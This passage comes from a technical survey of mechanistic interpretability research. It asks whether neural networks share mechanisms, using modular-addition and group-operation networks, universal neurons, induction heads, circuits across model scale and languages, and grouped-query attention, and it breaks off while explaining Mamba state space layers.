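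They used the dependence on a − b to classify networks automatically. They grouped the input pairs by their difference, measured how much the right answer's score varied within each group, and divided the average by the variation across all pairs. A result near 0 means the difference between the inputs explains most of the variation, as in a Pizza, and a result near 1 means it explains little. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. In a Pizza, only the sum of the two input vectors matters, so a small change to either vector has the same effect on the scores. A separate test measured how closely these effects matched, and found a match of 99 per cent for the network with constant attention and 33 per cent for the ordinary one.

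Zhong and colleagues blended learned and constant attention in different proportions to see which design choices favour each method. Networks tended to become Pizzas when attention was mostly constant and Clocks when it was mostly learned, with a fairly sharp switch between the two. Learned attention multiplies vectors by attention weights that depend on the input, which provides the multiplication a Clock needs. Wider networks needed a higher proportion of learned attention to become Clocks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. Some networks seemed to mix the two methods, using one at some frequencies and the other at others.

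Many of the networks fit neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, met Zhong and colleagues' standard for circular embeddings. Some networks arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Yet *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and lists Zhong and colleagues' paper among them. The standard may explain part of the discrepancy. It requires the four largest components of the embedding to be almost perfect waves on average, so a network with one clean circle and two untidy components would fail it. But Zhong and colleagues left the non-circular networks for later study, so the detailed accounts of Clocks and Pizzas cover a minority of the networks they trained.

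### One family, different members

Addition modulo p is one case of a more general task, combining two actions from a group. In mathematics, a group is a set of actions that can be combined and undone. Adding modulo p is equivalent to combining rotations of a regular p-sided polygon. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group, in which combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) used seven groups to test whether networks trained on related tasks learn related methods.

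They proposed a method that works for any finite group. It relies on representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each action a so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two actions. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each candidate answer c the score

score(c) = trace of ρ(ab) ρ(c)⁻¹

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c = ab, since the product is then the identity matrix. For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The Clock is therefore a special case, and choosing a frequency is the same as choosing a representation.

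Every group has a fixed list of basic representations from which all the others are built, so mathematicians can say in advance which features a network might learn. Chughtai and colleagues trained transformers and simpler feedforward networks on all seven groups, from four random starts each, and concluded that every network used this method. But the representations they learned varied. Across 50 training runs on rearrangements of five objects, most networks learned the "sign" representation, which records only whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, and the "standard" one, which uses four-by-four matrices. Some learned others as well or instead, and none learned the largest, which uses six-by-six matrices.

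Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer simple representations, but this was only a tendency. Networks learned the standard representation more often than a closely related one, even though the related one has matrices of the same size and performs better for the same total weight. Transformers also consistently learned fewer representations than the simpler networks, despite having more parameters. The researchers describe this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks share a family of methods, and against strong universality, in which they would all learn the same members of that family. They conclude that analyzing one network isn't enough to know what another will do, though they still hope for something like the periodic table of features that Olah and colleagues imagined.

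The random starting weights explain some of this apparent arbitrariness. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks with a single hidden layer and found that each neuron settles on one frequency. They proved, for a simplified version of the network, that frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that the winner is the one that starts out strongest and whose incoming and outgoing waves are best aligned. Someone who knew the starting weights could therefore predict much of what each neuron would become. An architecture-level theory starts from the architecture and data without the starting weights, so it could not make these predictions.

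### Two explanations of the same networks

The conclusion that all these networks share a method depends on that method having been described correctly. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated Chughtai and colleagues' experiment on rearrangements of five and six objects with the same network design, but reached a different explanation.

Stander and colleagues found that almost every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values. Each value corresponded to a coset, which here means a set of rearrangements with something in common, such as putting object 5 in position 1. In a typical neuron, the two rearrangements being combined each contribute one of five values. The two values cancel exactly when the combined rearrangement puts a certain object in a certain position. With five objects and five positions, 25 facts of this kind are enough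 to identify any rearrangement. On this account, the network checks which sets the answer belongs to and finds the one rearrangement that fits, without multiplying matrices. Stander and colleagues tested this explanation with causal experiments but warned that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about such conclusions, even for a task this simple.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that neither earlier paper had described. Each four-by-four matrix of the standard representation rearranges five evenly spaced vectors. A neuron that compares one of these vectors with a fixed direction can therefore take only five values, one for each position the vector can move to. The rearrangements that move it to the same position form a coset, so the matrices and the cosets are two aspects of the same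 mechanism.

Wu and colleagues also proposed a stricter test of an explanation, which is whether it lets researchers prove that a network is accurate with less work than trying every input. Their explanation led to a proof about three times faster than trying every input, and for 45 per cent of the networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. The other 55 per cent may work the same way but less cleanly, or may do something else. Wu and colleagues describe their result as a step towards unifying the accounts.

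Chughtai's and Stander's teams explained the same kind of network differently, whereas Zhong and colleagues claimed that different networks use different methods, the Clock and the Pizza. If a researcher had read one team's explanation of one network and the other team's explanation of another, the difference would have looked like evidence against universality. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) adds three tasks, each a different function of the same two rearrangements, such as doing a, then b, then undoing a. Researchers can use such tasks to study whether networks reuse the same parts when the function changes but the group does not.

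### A single algorithm behind the variety

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, claim that Clocks, Pizzas and simple feedforward networks all carry out the same abstract algorithm. They compare it with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number between 0 and 14 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, it must be 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13. If it also leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5, it must be 3, 8 or 13, so the number is 13.

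A prime such as 7 has no smaller factors other than 1, so exact sets of this kind aren't available. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks instead use approximate sets of numbers that are close together on one of the circles. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the answers with positive scores are 0, 1 and 2 at k = 1, and 1, 4 and 5 at k = 2. Only the right answer, 1, is in both sets. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and the network adds up the scores. A Clock and a Pizza both use this strategy but compute membership of the sets differently.

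The evidence comes from networks with one to four layers and from both prime and composite moduli. In the first layer, the input to nearly every neuron was close to the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* with the same frequency. Replacing the first-layer neurons with exact waves usually preserved the network's accuracy. Describing the later layers of transformers required a more complicated formula that also included waves in *a* + *b*. With the composite modulus 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact sets, as expected if they were doing something like the theorem.

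The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that if the frequencies are random and the number of frequencies m satisfies

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

then with probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δ times m, where n is the modulus. For n = 113, an even chance (ρ = 0.5) of a lead of a tenth of the maximum score (δ = 0.1) takes four frequencies. For n = 11,300, it takes eight. Multiplying the size of the task by a hundred only doubles the requirement, and in experiments the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

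Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings don't fit this prediction, because they learn all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) describes such a network, whose weights can be written out exactly. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduces the number to a handful, but they don't know why. They apply the logarithmic prediction only to networks with one of these additions. They also suggest that the same idea covers other groups, relying largely on Stander and colleagues' work on rearrangements. They present this as a conjecture because they did not test the many groups in between.

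Much the same team went further in a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), arguing that the Clock does not occur in practice. They examined the inputs to the first layer of feedforward neurons in a Clock and a Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both networks, the neurons for one frequency arranged all the pairs of numbers in a flat disc, as the Pizza's midpoints would. Two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variation. The team then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most strongly. The patterns were almost the same for learned and constant attention.

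In a fourth design, which keeps the vectors for a and b separate instead of adding them, the neurons arranged the pairs differently, on a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), which takes four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a flattened torus, and suggest that universality may mean networks learn either one common shape or a flattened version of it.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that the Clock can't arise in the first layer if the neurons are simple waves and the network treats its two inputs alike. The proof depends on those assumptions, which the networks they trained mostly satisfied. It doesn't overturn the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured between Clock and Pizza networks in how strongly the right answer's score depends on a − b (0.85 against 0.17). Zhong and colleagues looked at the final scores, while Moisescu-Pareja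 and colleagues concentrated on the neurons' inputs. A reasonable reading is that the networks compute their answers in more similar ways than the two names suggest, but differ in how completely their later steps remove the dependence on a − b. It would help if a team that had proposed neither account repeated the comparison.

### Agreement depends on the level of description

Whether networks that add modulo p are alike therefore depends on which of their properties one compares.

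| What is compared | Do the networks agree? |
|---|---|
| The sums they compute | Yes, since the networks studied get nearly every sum right |
| The use of several overlapping sets to narrow down the answer | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| The way the network combines a and b | No, according to Zhong and colleagues; almost, for learned and constant attention, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
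| The number of frequencies | Only within some designs |
| The particular frequencies or representations | No, they vary with the random start |

An abstract description supports universality only to the extent that it rules something out. If it is abstract enough, any two networks that do the same task will match it. "Adds a and b" is true of every network that does addition, so it doesn't show whether they work the same way inside. McCracken and colleagues' account is more informative because it could have turned out false. The number of frequencies might have grown in proportion to the modulus in every design, or the first-layer neurons might not have been waves.

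The most useful level of description for the bottom-up route is the most detailed one that still holds across networks, because it allows the most predictions about a network that nobody has examined. For modular addition, that description seems to be roughly that each neuron responds to waves of a single frequency, and that the network uses a few frequencies that depend on its starting weights. An exact list of one network's frequencies is more detailed, but it helps predict almost nothing about another network.

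### Whether the lesson carries over to language

Something similar happens in language models. The attention heads Trott studied in Pythia models developed at similar times in training but in different positions in the network. The circuits Makou and colleagues studied had different connections but apparently did the same thing.

The right level of description is much harder to find for language than for groups. Researchers had a complete list of a group's basic representations before they looked at any network, so they could say which ones the network had learned and which it had not. There is no such list for English. If two language models don't share a feature, they may have learned different members of one family, as in the experiments on groups, or there may be no family. Researchers can also keep making a description vaguer until both models fit it, and without a list it is harder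 to tell when they have gone too far. For example, a definition of induction heads that includes loose variants of induction covers more heads but predicts less about what each one does.

Language also has no formula for the right answer. Each pair of rearrangements has exactly one correct product, so Wu and colleagues could prove that a network was accurate. But many words can reasonably follow "the cat sat on the", and nobody can list all possible texts. The lack of a formula matters because it took the proof to show that the two earlier explanations of the same networks were incomplete. Both had passed the usual tests, in which researchers remove or replace a part and see whether performance changes. Researchers who study language models depend mostly on these tests.

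Even ordinary addition is less uniform than addition modulo p. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Quirke and Barez found that transformers trained to add multi-digit numbers handle the digits in parallel, with different algorithms for different positions. Two networks could therefore use the same algorithms for some digits and different ones for others. A language model must do thousands of other things besides addition. These extra tasks might make language models more alike, since extra tasks left fewer possible explanations of Méloux and colleagues' small networks, or they might lead to more shortcuts that vary from model to model.

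Chughtai and colleagues did not test larger models on practical tasks, and suggested that others look for universality in language models by studying mechanisms such as induction heads. Their results are a reason to examine several training runs before concluding that a mechanism is or isn't typical of an architecture. A researcher who had analyzed only one of their 50 networks would probably have found the sign and standard representations, but could not have known that other runs would learn different representations.

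## Do transformer language models share mechanisms?

Two language models are most likely to share mechanisms if they differ only in their random starting weights. Models that also differ in size, training text or design should have less in common, so this section takes the evidence in that order. Studies define "shared" differently. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) distinguish four ways two networks might be alike: they might produce the same outputs, reach them by the same steps, represent the same information, or contain individual parts that do the same jobs.

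### Neurons across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues looked for individual neurons that recur across models. They ran five copies of GPT-2 medium, trained on the same data from different random seeds, on 100 million tokens of text. They then matched each neuron in one copy with the neuron in each other copy whose activity correlated most closely with its own.

With tens of thousands of candidates to choose from, even an unremarkable neuron will have a fairly good match somewhere. The researchers therefore repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other copy with random mixtures of those neurons, and subtracted the result:

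excess(i) = average over the other models of [ max ρ(i, j) − max ρ(i, j′) ]

Here ρ is a correlation, j indexes the other model's neurons, and j′ indexes random mixtures of those neurons. The mixtures carry much the same information as the neurons, so a score near zero means that neuron i matches single neurons in the other models no better than it matches random mixtures of them.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, or 1.3 per cent, scored above 0.5. The share was about the same in Pythia 160M and reached 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle determines the cut-off, and the choice greatly affects the share. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on GPT-2 small and counted 11.33 per cent of neurons as universal with a cut-off of 0.4 but only 2.41 per cent with 0.6.

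The neurons that do recur are unusually easy to understand. They are mostly inactive but occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that detects a single thing. Many respond to one word or word fragment. For 18 of the 26 letters, Gurnee and colleagues found a universal neuron that responds most strongly to the letter by itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to places in Japan, to medical text, or when the previous token contains a comma.

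Some neurons are easier to identify by their effects. One in GPT-2 medium makes years between 1700 and 2050 more likely as the next token. Another hardly changes the ranking of next tokens but spreads probability more evenly among them. Neurons that promote a group of related tokens become more common after the middle of the network, but neurons that suppress such groups are more common in the last layers. This pattern was much the same in all five copies and in five Pythia models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The way these types of neuron are distributed across layers therefore seems to generalise across models much more than individual neurons do.

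Universal neurons may also matter more than other neurons. Nandan and colleagues found that setting the output of all the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, but they report that removing all the non-universal neurons had little effect. The second result is hard to believe without replication, because about 95 per cent of the neurons are non-universal. The first is more plausible, and the effect was strongest in the first layer, where damage affects all later layers.

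The low percentages mean that a catalogue of one copy's neurons would be of little use for another copy of GPT-2, let alone another model. The copies could still represent the same properties but divide them among neurons differently.

### Attention heads across training runs

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, made a similar comparison of attention heads. They trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models with two to 12 layers, running the training 50 times for each of the smaller configurations and five times for each of the largest. To compare two heads, they measured how similarly both distributed their attention on the same prompt, with a score of 1 meaning identical patterns. They averaged the scores over 100 prompts and, for each head, kept the best match in the same layer of every other run.

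In a model with eight layers, the average score was close to 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Most of the deeper models had a similar dip near the middle, and the dip was larger the more layers a model had. When the researchers allowed a head to match one in any layer, most of the best matches were still at a similar depth.

Even unrelated heads will have somewhat similar attention patterns, because heads can only attend to the current token and earlier ones, and many put most of their attention on the first token. A score of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that two heads are 70 per cent the same. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble other heads in their own layer, while those in the middle are more distinctive. A head is easier to match if the other model contains many like it, which may explain part of the dip. The scores also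 fell sharply as prompts grew from five tokens to 50, and prompts in practice are often much longer.

Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of models with two common optimisers, Adam and AdamW. AdamW shrinks the weights a little at every step, independently of the gradient. In the deeper models, heads were noticeably more consistent between runs with AdamW, though predictions were about equally good with either optimiser. Two laboratories could therefore train the same architecture on the same text to the same performance and still get different degrees of agreement between runs.

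Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream, the running total to which heads add their output, was more consistent across runs than the heads themselves. They compared residual streams using a score that ignores rotations, a looser test than comparing attention patterns entry by entry, so part of the difference may come from the measures. Still, one would expect such a difference if separate runs divide similar work among their heads in different ways.

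### Induction heads and in-context learning

Induction heads are the best evidence for a mechanism that recurs in models of different sizes. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They gave the models a repeated sequence of random tokens, and counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raised the predicted probability of that token coming next. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so a model cannot predict the repetition from what it learned about ordinary text.

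Such heads formed early in training in models of every size with at least two layers. At about the same time, the models abruptly got better at using earlier text to predict later text, which Olsson and colleagues call in-context learning. They measured it by subtracting the loss on the 50th token of a passage from the loss on the 500th. A more negative number means the model benefits more from the extra context.

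They then made the stronger claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. When they changed the architecture so that the heads could form earlier or later, the improvement moved with them. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. Some of the heads also did more than copy, for example by matching words that were only similar to earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence for each claim:

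| Claim about induction heads | Small models with only attention | Small models with feedforward blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

In large models, something else that develops at the same time could cause much of the improvement, so the case is weakest for the models people most want to understand.

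Part of the later disagreement comes from the definition. A head can pass the test on random tokens and still mostly do something else on ordinary text. This would explain how induction heads can turn up in so many models even though strict induction, by the estimate in the LessWrong dialogue, is only a small part of what they do. Olsson and colleagues' broader claim depends on looser kinds of matching, which are harder to specify and so harder to test.

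"In-context learning" also has two meanings. Olsson and colleagues use it for the fall in loss as a passage gets longer, but many researchers use it for a model's ability to learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Induction heads could explain most of the fall in loss but much less of the ability to learn from examples, so evidence about one is not enough to settle an argument about the other.

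When induction heads appear may depend on the training set-up as well as the architecture. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task and found that the time until an induction head emerged grew with the square of the input length.

### Circuits in larger models

Researchers can use the Pythia models to test whether whole circuits persist in larger models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) examined circuits in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points over 300 billion tokens of training. The paper used four simple tasks. One was the name-completion task that Chen and colleagues later used on GPT-2. Another gave the model a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and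 tested whether it preferred endings above 32. The other two required a pronoun of the right gender and a verb that agreed with its subject.

For each model at each point in training, they estimated how much every connection contributed to the task and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. They then scored the attention heads in each circuit against four types that earlier studies had described. The four types were induction heads, copy-suppressing heads, name-mover heads (which copy the correct name into the answer) and successor heads (which promote the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday").

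Most models developed induction heads soon after two billion tokens of training, and name-mover heads between two and eight billion. Performance on the relevant tasks improved at the same time or shortly afterwards. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn the tasks any faster. On the name task, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the time it takes these heads to form may limit how quickly a model of any size can learn the task.

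The roles of individual attention heads were less stable. In Pythia 160M, some heads gradually stopped performing a function and others began performing it, though the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models also had larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues conclude that an analysis of a small model can be informative about a larger one, and about the same model after further training.

Their evidence supports this for the steps of an algorithm rather than a list of components. It also depends on types of head that researchers had already defined in GPT-2 and other models. Such a scoring system can show that a larger model still has name-mover heads, but it can't detect a new type of head that only larger models develop. The circuits could also leave up to a fifth of each model's performance on a task unexplained, and that part might differ more between model sizes.

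The same type of head can hurt performance on a task in one model family and help in another. In GPT-2, copy-suppressing heads hurt performance on the name task by lowering the score of the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found that similar heads in Pythia help by lowering the score of the wrong name. The heads follow the same rule in both families, but judging them only by their effect on this task would make them seem to work in opposite ways.

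### Features in related models

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to compare models without relying on known types of attention head. But two models use different coordinates, and each autoencoder lists its features in its own order. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) dealt with the difference in order by running both models on the same text and pairing each feature with the one in the other model whose activity correlated most with it.

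They compared how the features are arranged relative to one another instead of comparing their coordinates. One measure calculates the distance between every two features in the first model and between their partners in the second, then checks whether the two sets of distances have the same ranking. Two maps of a country can be matched in the same way even if one is upside down. A second measure, singular value canonical correlation analysis, uses linear transformations to align the two sets of features.

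The main comparisons were of Pythia 70M with Pythia 160M, one generation of Google's Gemma 2B with another, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with the 9-billion-parameter version, and an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B. As a baseline, the researchers paired the same features at random many times. The real pairs scored significantly higher, and similarity was high in the middle layers of several pairs of models. Groups of features with a common theme, such as emotions, were also more alike across models than randomly chosen groups of the same size.

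This is evidence that related models arrange some of their features in similar ways. But beating random pairing shows only that the similarity isn't due to chance, and it may still be too weak for a researcher to carry findings from one model to the other. The filtering also favours agreement. Lan and colleagues kept only pairs that shared a word among the tokens that activated them most. They also removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, reasoning that these were probably mismatches, since not every feature has a partner. They report that this removal raised the scores significantly. The high scores therefore describe the features that can be matched, and don't show how much of each model those features make up.

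A stricter benchmark would be the agreement between two dictionaries for one model, which Paulo and Belrose found to be limited. The models in each main pair also come from the same family, so the results provide little evidence about models from different developers. Some similarity may extend beyond transformers, since *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found mostly similar features in transformers and in Mamba, a language model with a different architecture.

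### Circuits in English and Chinese

Comparing models trained on different languages tests whether shared mechanisms come from shared text. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-2 small, trained on English, with CPM-distilled, a Chinese model of the same size and architecture. They translated the name task into Chinese and had native speakers check it. To find the important heads, they replaced the activations of individual heads with those from a sentence with the names changed around, and measured the effect on the answer.

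Both models used largely the same method. Some heads detect which name occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name. The Chinese model was less reliable. It ranked the right name above the wrong one 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.5 per cent for GPT-2, and the right name was its top prediction only 57.5 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the English circuit contained "negative name mover" heads, which lower the score of the correct name, while the Chinese one had a copy-suppressing head instead. This difference may be at least partly in the name, because one of the two negative name movers they list, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, is the head that McDougall, Conmy and Rushing concluded suppresses copying. Zhang and colleagues do find that the connections differ, since the Chinese head takes its input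 directly from the heads that detect repeated names. On Trott's axes, the heads might therefore match in function but not in how they interact with other parts.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used BLOOM-560M, a single model trained on many languages. They recorded how often each head made a large contribution to the name task in English and in Chinese, and found a correlation of 0.72 between the two. As a control, they compared the English name task with an English task about past tenses, which gave a correlation of 0.48. Some heads are active in almost any task, so the 0.72 alone would overstate the evidence for a shared circuit.

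A model can use some different components for languages whose grammar differs. English marks the past tense on a verb, as in "walked", but Chinese doesn't. In a multilingual Qwen2 model, an attention head that copies the verb was active in both languages, while a past-tense head was frequently active only in English. For the English task, the model also used its feedforward blocks to change the form of the verb.

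The comparison of GPT-2 with the Chinese model has no control of this kind, since the researchers judged the two circuits by whether they contained the same types of head. It also covers only one task and two models. It is still important evidence, because the models learned from different text and could not have acquired the same circuit from the same English phrases. More likely, writers in both languages mention people by name and refer back to them, and a transformer can easily learn to handle this by finding the name that hasn't been repeated.

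### Models from different developers

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026) gives a less encouraging result for models from different families. It examines how transformers of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers, a simple task that allows clean causal experiments. Alibaba's Qwen models were highly consistent. At each size, a small set of attention heads wrote a signal that the model used for the comparison. Models from other families could also do the task, but the relevant information appeared much earlier in the network and was spread across many components.

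This is harder to dismiss than a mismatch between two circuit diagrams, because the families differ in where the information appears and how widely it is spread. The contrast is still broad, and the models might follow the same abstract procedure at different depths, as Clocks and Pizzas do according to McCracken and colleagues.

The study also shows why similarity within a family doesn't establish that transformers in general share a mechanism. Models in a family usually share a tokenizer, much of their training data and their developers' habits. The tokenizer could be particularly important for numbers, because a model that receives 4,817 as four digits has a different problem to solve from one that receives it in larger pieces. Families also differ in the design of their attention heads, which another recent comparison examines.

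### Attention design and the size of circuits

In the original transformer design, multi-head attention, each head computes three vectors at every position. The query represents what the head is looking for, the key is what it compares with the query, and the value is what it copies. For head i,

output(i) = softmax( Q(i) K(i)ᵀ / √d ) V(i)

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values for all positions, and d is the number of entries in each query. The softmax function turns the comparisons into shares of attention.

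To generate text, a model has to store the keys and values for every earlier token, and this takes a lot of memory. Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several heads share them:

output(i) = softmax( Q(i) K(g)ᵀ / √d ) V(g)

where g is the group that head i belongs to. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, has 28 query heads in each layer but only four sets of keys and values. Seven heads share each set, so the model needs a seventh of the storage. The heads in a group can attend to different tokens, but they have to choose from the same values.

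In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that this sharing concentrates circuits in fewer heads. The study compares three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped queries. It covers the name task, induction on random tokens, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80 per cent of its performance on the task.

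| Model | Attention | Removals for names | Removals for induction | Removals for facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Multi-head | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Multi-head | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Multi-head | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Grouped-query | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Grouped-query | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grouped-query | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The Qwen models needed fewer removals in every case, and size made less difference than family. Venkatesh concludes that larger models need not be harder to interpret, and that many commercial models may be easier to interpret than people assume because they also share keys and values. The important heads in Qwen stayed the same for easy and difficult facts, while those in the larger Pythia models changed. Qwen's consistency would help anyone who wanted to monitor a model by watching a few of its parts.

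However, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of attention. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in their training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that a proper test would train matched models with and without grouped queries. In the fact-recall task, the Pythia models also completed sentences while the Qwen models answered questions, and the table's figures come from 84 facts for Pythia and a different set of 230 for Qwen.

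Removals are also hard to compare between Qwen and Pythia, because removing a shared value in Qwen disrupts every head in its group and so can disable six or seven query heads. If every removal did so, breaking induction would mean disabling up to 36 query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 42 in the 7B model, more than the 22 and 28 in the comparable Pythia models. Breaking the name task would mean disabling six or seven, compared with two or three in Pythia. Counted in query heads, only fact recall is clearly more concentrated in Qwen, and that result depends on which facts are tested. When Venkatesh tested Pythia-6.9B on all 357 facts it could recall, instead of the 84 that all three Pythia models could recall, four removals were enough to break recall.

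In the two larger Qwen models, the critical heads for both names and facts were in the first layer. All later layers depend on that layer, so removing part of it could disrupt the model's general ability to process the prompt. This would also explain why the same heads mattered for easy and difficult facts. As a control, Venkatesh removed heads from other layers, which did no harm and sometimes improved performance. A more informative control would have tested whether removing the first-layer heads also ruined performance on unrelated tasks.

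Some of the measurements are also difficult to reconcile. Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M, though Tigges and colleagues had tracked the development of induction heads in that model. Venkatesh also argues that fact recall in Qwen collapses to a single bottleneck between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, because disabling all attention in the first layer reduced accuracy by 36.4 per cent in the smallest model and by 97.2 and 92.8 per cent in the others. But the number of removals needed in the smallest model is eight in the text and one in the table of results.

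Grouped queries may still plausibly change how a network distributes computation, because they limit what each head can copy. Researchers could test this by training small models on the same text from several seeds and varying only the number of heads that share a set of values. If sharing is the cause, circuits should become steadily more concentrated as the groups grow, even after correcting for group size. Bali and colleagues' experiment shows that training dozens of small models for such a comparison is feasible. Until someone runs this test, Qwen's concentrated circuits, which also appear in the number-comparison study, could be due as much to Alibaba's training methods as to the models' attention heads.

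### Distance from the frontier

None of these comparisons used models close in size to the most capable models of 2026. The studies that retrained models from different seeds used at most a few hundred million parameters. Tigges and colleagues traced circuits in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and the largest models in the feature-matching and number-comparison studies had 9 billion. Olsson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they ultimately wanted to understand models with billions or trillions of parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would be more than a hundred times as large as the 9-billion-parameter models.

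An earlier study that Venkatesh cites applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The standard techniques still worked, but the researchers only partly understood what the components they found were doing. This is evidence that the methods transfer to a larger model, which is easier to show than that the circuits transfer.

The tasks are also far from what people now use language models for. Researchers chose them partly because small models can do them. A frontier model might complete a sentence about Mary and John in much the same way as GPT-2, but write software using mechanisms that GPT-2 lacks. Tigges and colleagues also did not study the extensive further training that leading models go through after they learn to predict text.

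The smaller experiments give conflicting hints about larger models. Bali and colleagues found that individual heads became less consistent across seeds as models grew deeper, but Tigges and colleagues found that the steps of a few simple algorithms persisted through a fortyfold increase in size. To separate these effects at the frontier, a company would have to train one of its largest models several times from different random starts. This is the least likely comparison to happen because it would be so expensive, and Gurnee and colleagues kept to small models for the same reason. Researchers who study the largest models will mostly have to compare models from different companies, which differ in data, size and design.

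## Do findings survive a change of architecture?

Nearly all the models compared so far were transformers, so a finding that held in all of them might still depend on attention. Several newer designs use little attention or none. State space models such as Mamba and recurrent networks such as RWKV carry forward a fixed-size state instead of attending to all earlier tokens. Hybrids such as NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0 keep some attention but use recurrent layers for much of the mixing between tokens.

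Three things might carry over to such models. A method carries over if researchers can apply it to the new model and get useful results, whatever those results are. A feature carries over if both models represent the same property of the text. A circuit carries over if both models compute something by the same steps.

### How a state space model reads text

A Mamba layer, like a transformer layer, takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back. It handles tokens in order. At token i, it first mixes the token's vector with those of the three tokens before it, a step known as a short convolution. The result, c(i), determines how the layer updates its state:

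h(i) = A(i) · h(i − 1) + B(i)

Here h(i) is the state after token i, A(i) sets how much of each entry in the old state to keep, and B(i) is what to add. A(i) and B(i) both depend on c(i), so the text affects what the model remembers. Suppose one entry of the state is 4. A token that sets A to 1 and B to 0 leaves the entry at 4, while a token that sets A to 0 and B to 7 replaces it with 7. The layer then reads from the state:

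s(i) = C(i) · h(i) + D · c(i)

C(i) also depends on c(i) and selects the currently relevant part of the state, while D passes some of the current input straight through. The layer then multiplies s(i) by a gate that it calculates from the residual stream, and adds the result to the stream.

Writing out the update for several tokens shows what happens to earlier text:

h(i) = B(i) + A(i) B(i − 1) + A(i) A(i − 1) B(i − 2) + …

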